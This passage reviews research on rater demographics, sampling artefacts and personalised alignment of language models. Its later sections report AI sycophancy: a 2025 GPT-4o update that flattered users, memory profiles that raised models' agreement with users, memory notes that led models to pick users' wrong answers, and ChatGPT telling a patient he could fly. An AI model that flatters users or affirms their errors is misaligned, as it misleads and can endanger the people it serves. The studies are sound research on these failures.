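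*Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest claim that demographics can improve predictions. Its model contains several small networks, called experts, and sends each rating task to the two or three that seem to suit the text and the rater best. This was meant to let the experts specialise in how different groups judge. On a dataset of toxic comments with more than 17,000 raters, the model had lower errors than every competing model in every demographic group. It also did well on offensiveness and on the quality of doctors' communication, where people disagree a lot. It did worse on safety, where demographics predicted ratings poorly.

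But the model also received each rater's identity. In four of the five datasets, 85% to 92% of raters appeared in both the training and test data, so the model could have learned individuals' habits, as Orlikowski's models did. The toxicity dataset is more informative because only 40% of raters appeared in both. New raters there all received the same default identity, so only their demographics set them apart. However, Xu and colleagues did not report the model's errors on new raters separately. One competing model also received both identity and demographics and still did worse on toxicity, so some of the advantage must come from how Xu and colleagues' model is built. A version with shuffled demographics, like the control in the 2023 study, would show how much comes from the groups themselves.

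A developer can also train a separate model for each group. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, collected ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, each of whom judged five responses to prompts about gender. Women rated the responses as more toxic than men did. Liberals rated them as less emotionally aware than conservatives did, and white participants rated them lower on this measure than Black participants did. The analysis included rater intercepts, so it avoided the error that made POPQUORN's differences look certain.

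The researchers then fine-tuned seven language models with DPO on equal amounts of data from each group. Training on women's ratings instead of men's made the models' output about 3.5 percentage points less toxic. Training on ratings from liberals instead of conservatives, or from white instead of Black participants, raised emotional awareness by about 5 points. In each comparison, the model with the better score was trained on ratings from the group that had judged the original responses more harshly.

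These differences are small next to what the groups had in common. Fine-tuning on all raters' toxicity ratings reduced toxicity by about 24 points compared with no fine-tuning, roughly seven times the difference between training on women's and men's ratings. People within a group also disagreed widely, scoring between 0.33 and 0.44 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

The experiment supports the claim that a developer's choice of raters affects a model's behaviour. It is weaker evidence that the effect comes from the groups themselves, because all seven models learned from the same people. If the women in this sample were unusually strict, all seven would reflect it. Ali and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini to score the output, so the results do not show whether women would prefer the model trained on women's ratings.

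### A new user's first ratings

Demographics are most likely to help when a developer knows nothing else about someone. The 2023 study found no benefit from group layers, but even it accepts that group attributes can serve as base rates. How long a base rate stays useful depends on how quickly the person's own ratings replace it.

Suppose a developer wants to predict the average score that a new user will give. People's true averages have a variance of 100, and a single score varies around its rater's average with a variance of 400, after allowing for how the response usually scores. The best estimate combines a starting point with the user's own ratings:

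estimate = m + B × (y − m), with B = V / (V + N/n)

- m is the starting point, either the average of the whole population or that of the user's demographic group.
- y is the average of the user's ratings so far, and n is how many there are.
- V is the variance of people's true averages around the starting point.
- N is the noise variance of a single rating, here 400.
- B is the weight on the user's own ratings, between 0 and 1.

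Statisticians call this shrinkage because it pulls the user's average towards the starting point. The pull is stronger when there are few ratings. The expected error (root mean square) is √(V × (1 − B)).

With no ratings, B is 0 and the error is √100, or 10 points. If demographics remove 3% of the variance, roughly as they did in PRISM, V falls from 100 to 97 and the error falls to 9.85 points. With four ratings and no demographics, B is 100 / (100 + 100), or 0.5, and the error is √50, or about 7.1 points.

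| Ratings from the user | Error without demographics | Error with demographics |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 9.85 |
| 1 | 8.94 | 8.84 |
| 4 | 7.07 | 7.02 |
| 16 | 4.47 | 4.46 |

Suppose a user belongs to a group that averages 61.75, in a population that averages 60, and the user's first four ratings average 50. The developer would estimate 55.0 when starting from the population average and 56.0 when starting from the group average. The gap between the two estimates has fallen from 1.75 points before the first rating to 1 point, and it will keep shrinking as the user gives more ratings.

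We can also express the value of demographics as a number of ratings. If they remove a share R of the variance, they reduce the error as much as this many ratings would:

equivalent ratings = (N / V) × R / (1 − R), with V = 100

For R = 3%, that is about an eighth of one rating. Demographics and cultural zone together removed about 10% on average across the eight datasets, which would be equivalent to a little under half a rating. They would have to remove 20% to match a single rating.

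The variances are illustrative but plausible. They imply that two scores by the same person correlate at 0.2, close to the estimate of about 0.24 for POPQUORN. The more serious limitation is that the calculation covers only average scores, which do not affect which of two responses a user would prefer.

The same formula applies to a preference, such as how much more someone likes short answers than long ones. V is then the variance of that preference between people, and N is the noise in one comparison. When people differ little or their choices are noisy, N/V is larger and demographics are worth more comparisons. If N/V were 40 instead of 4, a 3% reduction would be worth about 1.2 comparisons.

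None of these studies estimates how much of the rater-by-response interaction demographics explain. The test on new raters in *Beyond Demographics* comes closest, because the model could also have learned that a group reacts more strongly to certain texts. The model hardly improved, which suggests that demographics explain little of the interaction in that study's tasks. HUMAINE suggests that age explains some of it when people rate chatbots.

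### Starting points and stereotypes

Using a group average as a starting point is defensible if the developer has measured the group difference on the same kind of judgement and checked that it helps predict new people's ratings. The group average should shift the starting estimate no further than the data justify, and the user's own ratings should count for more as they come in. In the example, the estimate starts at 61.75 instead of 60, then moves halfway towards the user's own average after four ratings.

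The same 1.75 points become a stereotype if a system uses them to assign settings by group. Suppose everyone in the higher group gets the settings for a generous rater and everyone in the lower group gets those for a strict one. About 43% of people would get the wrong settings, because their own average is on the other side of 60 from their group's. If the system keeps those settings even after a user's ratings contradict them, it never corrects the error.

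Telling a language model to answer as someone of a certain age and race carries a similar risk, because nobody has measured or limited how much the model adjusts its answers for that group. Xu and colleagues prompted Llama 3.3 70B to rate texts as people with particular demographics would. On politeness and doctors' communication, its predictions were worse than giving every text the dataset's average score. Some of that error may come from how the model uses a rating scale, but a developer would still have made better predictions with the average, which ignores both the text and the group.

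Group membership is probably more informative to a developer when the content concerns that group. Orlikowski and colleagues cite research by Goyal and colleagues in which LGBTQ raters tended to find homophobic content more toxic than other raters did. A developer could reasonably give users who have said they are LGBTQ a lower starting threshold for filtering such content, provided those users can change it. This difference in toxicity ratings would not justify guessing how long or formal they like answers to be.

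For ordinary matters of style, such as whether someone wants short answers, it is easier to ask the user directly than to infer the preference from demographics. PRISM-X participants also found written instructions more acceptable than demographic inferences. A few early ratings can also place a user in one of the value-profile clusters, which predicted ratings better than the best single demographic grouping. Demographics are most useful when a developer has to choose settings before the user has said or rated anything. In the example, about two thirds of their benefit is gone after four ratings.

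## Patterns produced by who was sampled and what they rated

A group average is a useful starting point for a new user only if the group difference exists outside the data that revealed it. Some differences are sampling artefacts, which would not recur in a new sample. Several things can produce such an artefact:

- **Too few people per group.** A handful of strict raters can make a small group look strict, as in POPQUORN.
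- **Unusual recruits.** People over 65 who do paid tasks online may be more at ease with computers than most people of their age.
- **Self-chosen topics.** Groups that ask about different things receive different answers to rate.
- **Uneven assignment.** One group may happen to receive milder or stranger items than another.
- **Many comparisons.** Someone who tests 100 non-existent differences at the 5% level will find about five of them significant.

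Suppose everyone gives answers about cooking 75 points and answers about a war 55. If 80% of one group's questions and 40% of another's are about cooking, and the rest are about the war, the groups will average 71 and 63 although their tastes are identical. This case fits the definition imperfectly, because the gap will recur in any new sample whose members choose topics in the same way. It disappears only when both groups rate the same things.

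### What different people talk about

PRISM let participants choose their topics. Kirk and colleagues used software to sort the opening prompts into 22 topics, with about 30% fitting none of them. For each topic, they estimated how the chance of a person raising it varied with gender, age, ethnicity, religion and region of birth. They adjusted for the type of conversation and because each person had several conversations.

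Eleven percent of the identity coefficients were significant at the 99% level. Chance alone would produce about 1%, so perhaps one in eleven of these significant results is a false positive. Women and non-binary people raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more than men did. Older people asked more about elections and travel, Black participants asked less about climate change than white participants, and people from every other region asked less about abortion than Americans did.

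The groups' prompts still had a lot in common, and 84% of the small clusters of similar prompts were at least as demographically mixed as random draws would be. Topic choice cannot explain all the disagreement in PRISM, because scores differed even where the prompts and answers were nearly identical.

Correcting for topic would not make the conversations equivalent, because the topics are broad. Under "Religion and Spirituality", one participant asked what Christianity is and another asked whether it is the only true way to God. The first may be satisfied with the answer they got and the second offended by theirs, even if they would agree about both answers if they saw both.

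### How the ranking of models depends on the sample

Topic choice also affects which model seems best. For this analysis, Kirk and colleagues used 6,669 conversations by 1,246 participants, with equal numbers of each conversation type. They ranked the 21 models by how much time an imaginary person would spend on each while repeatedly moving between them. This person is more likely to move to a model that wins more of its comparisons with the current one.

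The researchers then repeated the ranking on 1,000 random draws of 100 participants. With so few people, noise spread the collective preference fairly evenly over the ten leading models. A developer who asked 100 people which model was best could easily have got a different answer by asking another 100.

The ranking also varied by subject and region. Zephyr-7b did well in controversial conversations but not in unguided ones, and Claude 2 did the reverse. Compared with the overall ranking, PaLM 2 was four places lower among participants in the United States, Llama 7B was seven places lower in Asia, and Mistral 7B was seven places higher in Africa.

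The regional changes in ranking are hard to interpret. The American and British samples included at least 300 people each, which left no more than 900 for the rest of the world. A ranking for one region therefore probably uses ratings from one or two hundred people, few enough for chance alone to change the models' ranks. These are also the largest changes among 21 models, and the largest of many random changes will usually look impressive. A fair test would compare them with the largest changes in random groups of raters of the same size.

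Kirk and colleagues also looked for features of the responses that might explain the scores. Longer responses, numbered lists and a closing question were associated with higher scores. Line breaks and phrases such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions" were associated with lower scores, and refusals with even lower ones. Together, these features explained only 6% of the variance. The other 94% combines personal taste with differences in response accuracy, prompt difficulty and participants' leniency, as well as noise.

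### Who chooses the model and who loses by it

If different samples prefer different models, the choice of sample can benefit some users at the expense of others. Kirk and colleagues simulated this by drawing panels from their representative American sample and letting each panel pick the model it had rated highest on average. They then measured how well that model suited various parts of the population, using its average score and how often people had chosen it from the opening responses.

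Panels of 10, 20 or 50 people picked a poor model more often than panels of 100. Among panels of 100, all-male panels did worse than mixed ones for the American sample as a whole. All-white panels seemed to do slightly better than mixed ones for the whole sample, but worse for people who were not white. A developer who looked only at the overall average would have preferred the all-white panel and missed that loss.

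The simulation probably exaggerates the harm to people outside the panel. The panels and the populations they chose for came from the same few hundred participants. A mixed panel includes some of the women whose welfare counts in the result, while a panel of men includes none. Even if men and women had identical tastes, the mixed panel would have an advantage, because its choice would reflect some of those women's scores, including their random errors. Drawing the panels from one half of the participants and measuring welfare in the other half would remove this advantage.

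No panel could have chosen a model that satisfied everybody. The best single model in the American sample won at most 45% of the time when it appeared with three others drawn at random, compared with 25% for a model no better or worse than its rivals. Against all 20 other models at once, it would win less often. Kirk and colleagues reasonably conclude that we should not expect one model to satisfy everyone's preferences, but differences in taste don't explain every loss, because some raters will have received a weak answer from the best model on that one prompt or had no strong preference.

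### A false clue about Hindu raters

A group of raters may receive unusual items even when researchers supply them. Maurer and colleagues found an example while searching four datasets of harmful language for effects of rater characteristics, linguistic features, and combinations of the two. One model could contain up to 5,264 candidate effects. If none were real, ordinary tests at the 5% level would still flag about 260.

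To avoid this, the researchers used a horseshoe prior, which is a statistical assumption that pulls small or uncertain estimates close to zero and leaves large, well-supported ones mostly alone. They counted an effect as surviving if its 90% credible interval excluded zero. (A credible interval is the range that contains the effect with a given probability, according to the model and the data.)

The Measuring Hate Speech dataset has about four raters per comment. No demographic characteristic survived on its own in this dataset, but being Hindu survived in combination with the number of words that software could not assign to a part of speech, such as slang, misspellings and text in non-Latin script. Hindu raters apparently found comments with many such words less hateful than other raters did.

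When Maurer and colleagues inspected the comments, they found that those with the most non-standard text had, by coincidence, gone to more Hindu raters, who tended to call them not hateful. Four ratings per comment are too few for a statistical model to separate mild comments from lenient raters very precisely, so an effect of the comments can easily appear in the model as an effect of the raters' religion. Without inspecting the comments, it would be easy to invent a cultural explanation, such as that Hindu raters are more used to text that mixes languages.

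The effect remained when the model used a horseshoe prior and included rater and item intercepts, so good statistical practice did not prevent the mistake. A reward model trained on the same data and given each rater's religion could learn the same false rule and apply it to Hindu users. The researchers recognised the artefact by reading the comments. A firmer test would be to show the same comments to new Hindu and non-Hindu raters.

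### Effects that appear in only half the raters

Maurer and colleagues also tested whether their findings would hold for new raters. They used D3CODE, the offensiveness dataset listed as D3 in the earlier comparison of safety datasets, because it has about 32 raters per comment. They randomly split its 4,309 raters into two halves with similar demographics and fitted the same model to each half.

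Only about half of the surviving effects appeared in both halves of the data. For example, the effect of how much importance a rater attached to protecting vulnerable people from harm appeared in both, but the combined effect of coming from Egypt and the number of abusive words in the comment appeared only in the first.

It is tempting to conclude that the other half of the effects were artefacts. Lost statistical power is an equally good explanation, because each model had only half the raters. Suppose that every effect is real and that each half has a probability p of detecting it. Both halves will detect it with probability p², and at least one will with probability 2p − p². The share of surviving effects that appear in both is then:

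p² / (2p − p²) = p / (2 − p)

If p is two thirds, this share is one half. The D3CODE result is therefore what we would see if all the effects were real and each half had a two-thirds chance of detecting each one. We would also see roughly the same result if half the effects were real and easy to detect, and the rest were flukes.

Comparing the estimates would be more informative than counting the effects that pass the 90% threshold in both halves. Suppose an effect is 0.10 in one half and 0.08 in the other, both with a standard error of 0.05. If we ignore the shrinkage, the first would pass the threshold and the second would just miss it, although the two estimates agree closely. A much more informative failure would be an effect of 0.10 in one half and −0.10 in the other, because the estimates have opposite signs.

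Agreement between the halves is also limited as evidence, because both rated the same comments and came from the same recruitment, so an artefact of either would appear in both. Maurer and colleagues therefore drew three subsets of another dataset, of toxic social media comments, with different people and different comments in each. The only individual rater characteristics that held up in all three were whether the person was fine with seeing the comment and whether they thought it should be removed. Both nearly restate the rating, since people who want a comment removed will usually call it toxic. The three subsets together contained only about 16% of the data, and the researchers acknowledge that other effects might have held up in the full dataset.

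### Whether a group's other opinions carry over

An artefact in the ratings could matter more if a model generalises from it. People from one country might prefer a certain style of answer about cooking, and a model trained on their choices might also pick up views on religion or the environment that are common in that country. Research published by Anthropic makes this more plausible, although it involved no human raters. Researchers told a model to love owls and had it generate sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers showed a stronger preference for owls.

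In *Do LLMs Learn Hidden Preferences from Neutral Feedback?*, Priyank Shethia and a colleague at Stanford tried a version of the experiment with human raters, and they describe the work as preliminary and exploratory. They took about 600 pairs of responses per country from PRISM's unguided conversations for the United States, Britain, Chile and Mexico. They used DPO to train one copy of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small language model, on each country's choices. Then they gave all four copies 2,556 questions from international opinion surveys and compared the models' answers with those of people in each country.

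The copy trained on British ratings matched American opinion slightly better than the copy trained on American ratings did, which suggests that the raters' opinions did not carry over. On a scale where 1 means identical distributions of answers, all four copies scored about 0.74 against American and British opinion and 0.70 to 0.72 against Chilean and Mexican opinion.

One of the study's measures, a model's match with its own country minus its average match with the other three, could easily have been misleading. Every copy matched American and British opinion best, so a copy that had learned nothing from its raters would score about +0.02 as the "American" model and about −0.02 as the "Chilean" one. Comparing different copies on the same country's answers avoids this problem.

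The models did differ slightly in style. The American copy used more colons and a more varied vocabulary, and the British copy used more question marks. These were the only 3 of 22 features with a reliable difference. If none of the features really differed and the tests were independent, three or more would still show such a difference by chance about one time in ten. A classifier that used style to tell the two copies apart was right 52.7% of the time, barely better than guessing.

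Even a larger difference in style would not have shown that the raters' tastes caused it. American and British participants asked different questions and saw different responses, so the difference in colon use might have come from the topics. Each country also had only one trained copy of the model, and two copies trained on the same data can differ by chance. Training several copies on random mixtures of raters from both countries would show how much difference to expect without any effect of country.

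The failure to find shared opinions is also weak evidence that opinions never carry over. Shethia and a co-author note that the small dataset, the strength of what the model learned in pretraining, noise in training, or an insensitive survey test could explain the result.

A related result from Ali and colleagues has a similar weakness. Their models trained on women's and men's toxicity ratings differed in toxicity but not detectably in emotional awareness (p = 0.86). The researchers conclude that group preferences affect only the quality that people rated. But in their other experiments the two qualities were linked, since training on everyone's toxicity ratings reduced toxicity by about 24 points and also raised emotional awareness by about 7. In the same proportion, the 3.5-point toxicity difference between the women's and men's models would produce a difference of only about 1 point in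 emotional awareness. The p-values for the study's other comparisons imply a standard error of 1 to 2 points on that measure, so the study would not have detected a difference this small.

### What each remedy rules out

Researchers can prevent or detect most of these artefacts, but each remedy works only against some of them.

| Remedy | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Several people rate the same items | Differences in topic or in the answers people saw | Unusual recruits |
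| The same person rates an item twice | Mistaking a one-off answer for taste | Stable habits, such as strictness |
| Random assignment of items | Groups choosing, or systematically receiving, different items | Coincidences in small groups |
| Reweighting to the population | Wrong proportions of the groups measured | Unusual people within a group |
| Testing on new raters | Quirks of the original raters | Flaws in the items or in recruitment |
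| Hypotheses fixed in advance | Reporting the best of many results | Flaws in the design |

Zhang and colleagues combined two of these remedies in their five-country survey by giving each participant 20 prompts drawn at random from a shared set of 60. Any differences between French and Brazilian participants therefore cannot be due to their choosing different topics. Translation could still cause differences, since a response may sound warmer in Portuguese than in French even when professionals have translated it.

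The false result about Hindu raters came from a coincidence, which random assignment would not reliably have prevented. When a group is small, balancing the assignment is safer, so that every comment goes to the same number of people from each group being compared.

Reweighting comes from opinion polling. If a group makes up a share P of the population and a share S of the raters, each of its members gets the weight:

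w = P / S

Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, tested a simple version of this weighting on training data. They simulated a population in which half the people were more likely than the other half to call a tweet offensive. For each tweet, their unbalanced training set had six ratings from the more tolerant type and three from the less tolerant type. Dividing each type's share of the population by its share of the ratings gives weights of 0.5 / (2/3) = 0.75 for the more tolerant type and 0.5 / (1/3) = 1.5 for the less tolerant type. Each rating from the less tolerant type should therefore count twice as much, so the researchers included it twice.

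After reweighting, the model's predicted probabilities for offensive language matched the share of people who found a tweet offensive about as well as if the training data had been balanced from the start. For hate speech, which was rarer in the data, reweighting brought no clear improvement except on ambiguous tweets. The simulation was also a favourable case, because Eckman and colleagues had created the two types of rater and knew which type had given each rating, whereas real raters differ in ways that nobody has measured.

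Copying ratings also adds no information. Survey statisticians estimate the effective number of ratings by squaring the sum of the weights and dividing by the sum of their squares. Here that is 12² / (6 × 1² + 3 × 2²), or 8, so the nine ratings count as eight equally weighted ones. The loss is small here, but if five people have to represent a tenth of the population, a large weight also magnifies whatever is unusual about them.

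Petrova and colleagues reweighted HUMAINE's results to match American and British census data. They also used partial pooling, a form of shrinkage that limits the error from small groups. Neither step removes the effect of self-chosen topics. In the example with cooking and war, weighting the two groups by their shares of the population changes the overall average but leaves the groups at 71 and 63. Weighting the two topics equally within each group would bring both groups to 65, if the topics are narrow enough that the questions within them are comparable.

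HUMAINE also assigned models to participants unevenly. An algorithm chose which two models each participant compared, favouring pairs whose ranking was still uncertain. It ran separately for each of 22 demographic groups, so different groups could see different mixtures of pairs. The statistical model corrects for this only if a single strength score for each language model, adjusted for each group, is enough to predict the result of every pairing.

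Ali and colleagues tested five kinds of rating against several demographic characteristics, then trained models on the significant contrasts. Fixing hypotheses in advance would have helped. A contrast is more likely to be significant when chance has exaggerated it, so ratings from new people would have given a fairer estimate of how much the choice of group matters.

### A study that combines the remedies

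Suppose researchers want to know whether people over 55 like formal answers more than people under 35 do. They publish this question and their planned analysis before collecting data. They prepare 120 everyday prompts, each with a formal and an informal answer of the same length and accuracy, and recruit 300 people from each age group. Half of each group come from a crowdwork platform and half from a panel that invites randomly selected households, so the researchers can check whether crowdworkers' preferences are unusual.

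Each person compares the two answers for 30 prompts and repeats 15 of these comparisons later. The researchers assign prompts so that both age groups see each one equally often, and each prompt receives 150 first judgements. Finally, each person holds two conversations on any subject and compares a formal and an informal answer at each turn.

How small a difference could this study detect? Assume that the rate at which people choose the formal answer has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points between individuals, and that the age difference varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 10 points. Then:

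standard error = √( 2 × (0.20² + 0.25/30) / 300 + 0.10² / 120 ) ≈ 0.020

The term 0.25/30 is the noise from observing only 30 choices per person, and the last term accounts for sampling only 120 of the prompts people might ask. With a standard error of 2 points, the study has about an 80% chance of detecting an age difference of 5.6 points. If everyone judged the same 30 prompts instead, the standard error would rise to about 2.6 points.

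The researchers then repeat the study with 600 new people and 120 new prompts. They compare the two estimates of the age difference directly, and check whether knowing age improves predictions for the new individuals. If each session takes 45 minutes, paying all 1,200 people PRISM's rate of £9 an hour would cost £8,100, before recruitment fees. A research group could afford this, but the study would answer only one question about one pair of age groups.

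The larger drawback is that the conversations become less natural, because people have to judge answers to questions they didn't ask. Someone with no interest in mortgages may not care how a model explains them, so assigned prompts probably produce more non-attitudes. Assigned prompts also miss questions that matter a great deal to one person, such as the PRISM participant who wanted to know how to support a younger brother exploring his gender expression.

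Comparisons between models are harder to control after the first answer. HUMAINE kept its comparisons fair by sending each message to both models at once. But if one model replies with a question and the other with a full answer, no single message is a natural reply to both. Separate conversations with each model would be more realistic, but they could soon be about different things. PRISM gave up some control by letting people choose their topics freely, which Kirk and colleagues acknowledge complicates controlled experiments and reduces statistical power.

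The two free conversations help check what the controlled part left out. If older people prefer formal answers only on the assigned prompts, a developer has little reason to use the result. If the age difference appears only in the free conversations, it most likely comes from what people chose to ask about, and a model can adapt to the question without knowing anyone's age.

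## When matching a person's preferences is good for that person

A careful study can establish that someone really does prefer formal answers, or gentle ones. Their choices alone cannot establish that they are better off getting them. The argument for personalised alignment depends on that further claim and on several others:

1. People want different things from the same request.
2. These differences are stable enough to learn.
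3. A model can act on what it has learned.
4. Getting what one prefers is usually good for one.
5. Nobody else suffers for it.

Whether the argument succeeds can depend on the kind of preference. For example, all five premises might hold for preferences about the length of an answer, while the fourth fails for preferences about medical facts.

### What a personalised model could do better

*Personalisation within bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) provided the first systematic list of the benefits and risks of personalising language models, before ChatGPT adapted to individual users. A later version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2024.

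The clearest benefit is that responses suit the person better. A tutor that knows what a student already understands can skip it, and a model that knows where a user lives can describe the law that applies there. People who write in a dialect or a second language would need to rephrase their requests less often.

A model could also respect values its developers don't share. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues mention an earlier system that gave mainly Western reference points when someone asked what a wedding looks like. A personalised model asked to help plan a wedding could start from the user's own customs.

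The third benefit is that one group's norms would no longer shape the answers everyone gets. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues argue that ordinary training already personalises a model to the contractors who supplied the ratings. They call this the "tyranny of the crowdworker". A developer who declines to personalise a model to its users therefore still imposes the contractors' preferences on them. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues cite one project in which five contractors supplied half the data and another in which about 20 workers supplied 80%.

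Many of the risks on their list are side effects of the benefits. People may rely too heavily on a very useful model, or grow attached to a warm one and tell it more than they should. Some of these harms would come from a system that works badly, and others from one that works "too well".

### Whether there is enough to learn

One objection to personalising models is that differences in taste may be too small to justify the trouble, and that pooled models already serve hundreds of millions of people well enough. Gârbacea replies that satisfied users have never had a better-fitting model to compare with pooled ones. PRISM-X gave people that comparison, and they ranked the personalised model above the pooled one only 51% of the time.

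Gârbacea's other reply, that averages can hide people whose tastes are far from the majority's, is stronger. If personalisation made no difference to 95% of users, and the other 5% preferred the personalised model nine times out of ten, the overall figure would be 52%. The PRISM-X result is compatible with a large benefit for a few people. In the original PRISM data, no single model won more than 45% of its four-way contests.

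One objection to the second premise is that preferences change with mood and wording, and that some ratings are non-attitudes. Gârbacea answers that communication style, expertise and interests change slowly, while urgency and the desired level of detail depend on the situation, so a system should learn the two kinds at different speeds. This is sensible, but the system has to find out which kind each preference is, and few users supply enough repeated evidence to tell.

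OpenAI took a cautious approach to this problem in October 2026, when it revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. Under the revised version, as KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) explains, a model should not treat a request made in one context as a lasting preference unless the user says it is one. Someone who asks for a short answer while boarding a train should not keep getting short answers afterwards. The drawback is that users with steady preferences may have to state them.

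For the third premise, Gârbacea cites gains of 15 to 30% over unpersonalised baselines on LaMP. LaMP mostly scores a model on reproducing what a particular person wrote or chose, so a model can do well by imitating habits. Predicting which answer a person will like has proved much harder, and the best controlled gain on PRISM's full set of raters was about half a percentage point. The premise is most likely to hold when users state what they want, because the model then has to follow an instruction instead of guessing.

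### When a profile makes a model agree

The fourth premise is the most doubtful. A person may prefer an answer because it is right or because it agrees with them, and a high score doesn't show which. In April 2025 an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o sycophantic, although the company's Model Spec discouraged this. In its explanation, quoted in *SpecEval* (2025), OpenAI mentioned an additional reward signal based on user feedback.

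That update went to everybody, and in PRISM-X sycophancy rose in the pooled model too, so a model can learn to flatter without information about the user. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested whether adding such information increases sycophancy. For two weeks, 38 American college students used the study's chatbot for whatever they would normally ask a language model, averaging 90 queries each. Five models then gave advice on personal conflicts, with and without information from these conversations. A language model judged whether each answer suggested that the user had done anything wrong.

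A memory profile of the user raised this kind of agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. It made no significant difference for Llama 4 Scout or GPT 5.1.

Some of the increase has nothing to do with the person. When made-up conversations replaced the user's own, agreement still rose by 15% for Llama and 9% for Gemini. Llama's increase with real conversations was 25%, so more than half of it may come from including any long conversation in the input. For Gemini, most of the increase appeared only with the profile.

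Agreeable advice is hard to mark as wrong. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) used questions with accepted answers: 398 on science and medicine, and 200 moral choices on which crowdworkers had largely agreed. For each question, a language model generated a misconception that would lead a user to a wrong answer, and two models then simulated a conversation in which the user expressed it. The model under test then answered the original question with either no added context, the whole conversation, or notes that one of three commercial memory systems had extracted from it.

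Their measure of sycophancy counts only questions that the model can answer correctly on its own:

sycophancy = P( model picks the user's wrong answer | model is right without context )

The results for GPT-5.2 were:

| What the model received | Science and medicine: accuracy | Science and medicine: sycophancy | Moral choices: accuracy | Moral choices: sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 87.9% | 1.3% | 94.8% | 1.0% |
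| Whole conversation | 87.9% | 1.1% | 89.7% | 5.7% |
| Notes from Zep | 85.7% | 3.7% | 78.6% | 18.1% |
| Notes from MemOS | 86.3% | 2.6% | 62.3% | 34.3% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 85.7% | 3.5% | 55.7% | 41.2% |

The damage was small on science and medicine. On the moral choices, which had two options each, the model did barely better than chance with Mem0's notes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 1.6% with the whole conversation to 40.2% with Mem0.

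The notes do more damage than the conversation because they leave so much out. Mem0 stored an average of 1.3 short notes per moral conversation and mostly left out what the assistant said. When the assistant had challenged the misconception instead of supporting it, sycophancy fell from 24.8% to 15.7% with Zep but only from 43.7% to 42.1% with Mem0. If the user then accepted the correction, Mem0's figure fell to 6.9%. Mem0 had apparently recorded the user's opinion well enough, but the answering model gave it too much weight.

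Memory also passes on users' true beliefs. When the user was right and the model was wrong, the notes led the model to the correct answer in 72 to 87% of moral cases and 38 to 43% of other cases. Whether memory improves accuracy depends on how often users are right. If these rates apply to GPT-5.2 with Mem0, its accuracy on the moral choices rises by about 4 points when the user is right and falls by 39 when the user is mistaken, so users would have to be right about 90% of the time for memory to help. On science and medicine, they would only have to be right a third of the time. But supplying the whole conversation instead of notes corrected about as many of those errors, without the extra sycophancy.

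Every conversation in the main test contained a misconception, so these figures show how easily notes can mislead a model, not how often they do. The conversations were also artificial. Human raters found 76% of the moral ones at least partly realistic, compared with 94% of real chats.

The moral results raise a further problem, because the same behaviour can count as success or failure. Poole and Jahanbakhsh wanted a value profile to change a model's advice about the residency, whereas Bensal and colleagues count it as an error when a user's stated norm changes the model's moral choice. The two positions are compatible if the right behaviour depends on what the user is asking. Someone deciding how to spend six months of their own life can reasonably expect advice that starts from their values, but someone who asks which of two actions is right wants a judgement and gains little from hearing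 their own opinion repeated.

Other benchmarks describe more ways for a profile to mislead. *PersistBench* (2026) found that a model may defer to expertise the user once claimed, or flatter an identity recorded in the profile. *OP-Bench* (2026) also tests whether a model will confirm a "memory" it never stored. Suppose a user said last year that they were a nutritionist and now asks whether a supplement is safe with blood thinners. The old remark may help the model choose its vocabulary, but the model needs evidence to judge whether the combination is safe. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) defines the failure similarly, as relying on old memories when the new task calls for facts or updated information.

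A defender of personalisation can reply that these are engineering faults. Bensal and colleagues substantially reduced sycophancy, without weakening factual recall, by including the assistant's turns in memory or summarising the conversation. *When Personalization Misleads* (2026) reports a different method that restored factual accuracy without making the model less personal. GPT 5.1's result in the advice study shows that a profile does not always increase agreement.

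The better reply is that the fourth premise is much more plausible for preferences that people stand by after thinking about them than for whatever pleases them at the time. People may enjoy agreement, but when PRISM asked participants what they wanted from a model, the most common adjective was "factual". A model that followed this wish would correct them when they were wrong.

### Effects that appear later

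Longer use might affect what people want. Gârbacea warns of "value lock-in", in which a model caters so comfortably to someone's present tastes that the person never reconsiders them. A company could also shift users' preferences toward what suits its business. Satisfaction scores would not reveal either problem, because the users would be satisfied.

Some of the evidence on flattering and companion-like models comes from single cases. Jain and colleagues cite a man who became convinced, over 300 hours of conversation with ChatGPT, that he had discovered a new mathematical formula. In another case, ChatGPT told a psychiatric patient that he could jump off a 19-storey building and fly if he believed hard enough. These cases show that serious harm is possible, but not how common it is or whether personalisation contributed.

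Google DeepMind's five-day trial, in which closeness grew with or without a profile, was too short to reveal dependence.

### What a profile gives away

A developer that avoids collecting sensitive facts may still end up with them. Gârbacea notes that models can infer political views, health conditions or sexual orientation from apparently innocent preferences. In Jain and colleagues' study, two models tried to infer each participant's politics after two weeks of chats. Participants rated GPT 4.1 Mini's understanding as at least somewhat accurate in 71% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4's in 45%.

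A model that called everyone liberal might have roughly matched the lower figure, because 17 of the 38 participants (45%) had described themselves as liberal or very liberal. The 71% is harder to explain that way, and it came from two weeks of ordinary use by people who had not set out to discuss their politics with a researcher.

Personalisation may also encourage people to reveal more about themselves. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues cite a study in which personalisation made consumers more willing to disclose personal information to a digital assistant.

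Leaving demographic labels out of a profile only partly protects the user. A note that someone wants recipes suitable for Ramadan implies their religion, but the recipes would be worse without the note.

Even accurate information can reach the wrong audience. In an example from OpenAI's revised Spec, a user who once told the model that she was pregnant later asks it to draft a message to her colleagues, and the draft should not mention the pregnancy. KIberblick points out that such a disclosure is a realistic danger for anyone who uses one assistant for both private questions and work emails.

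### Other people

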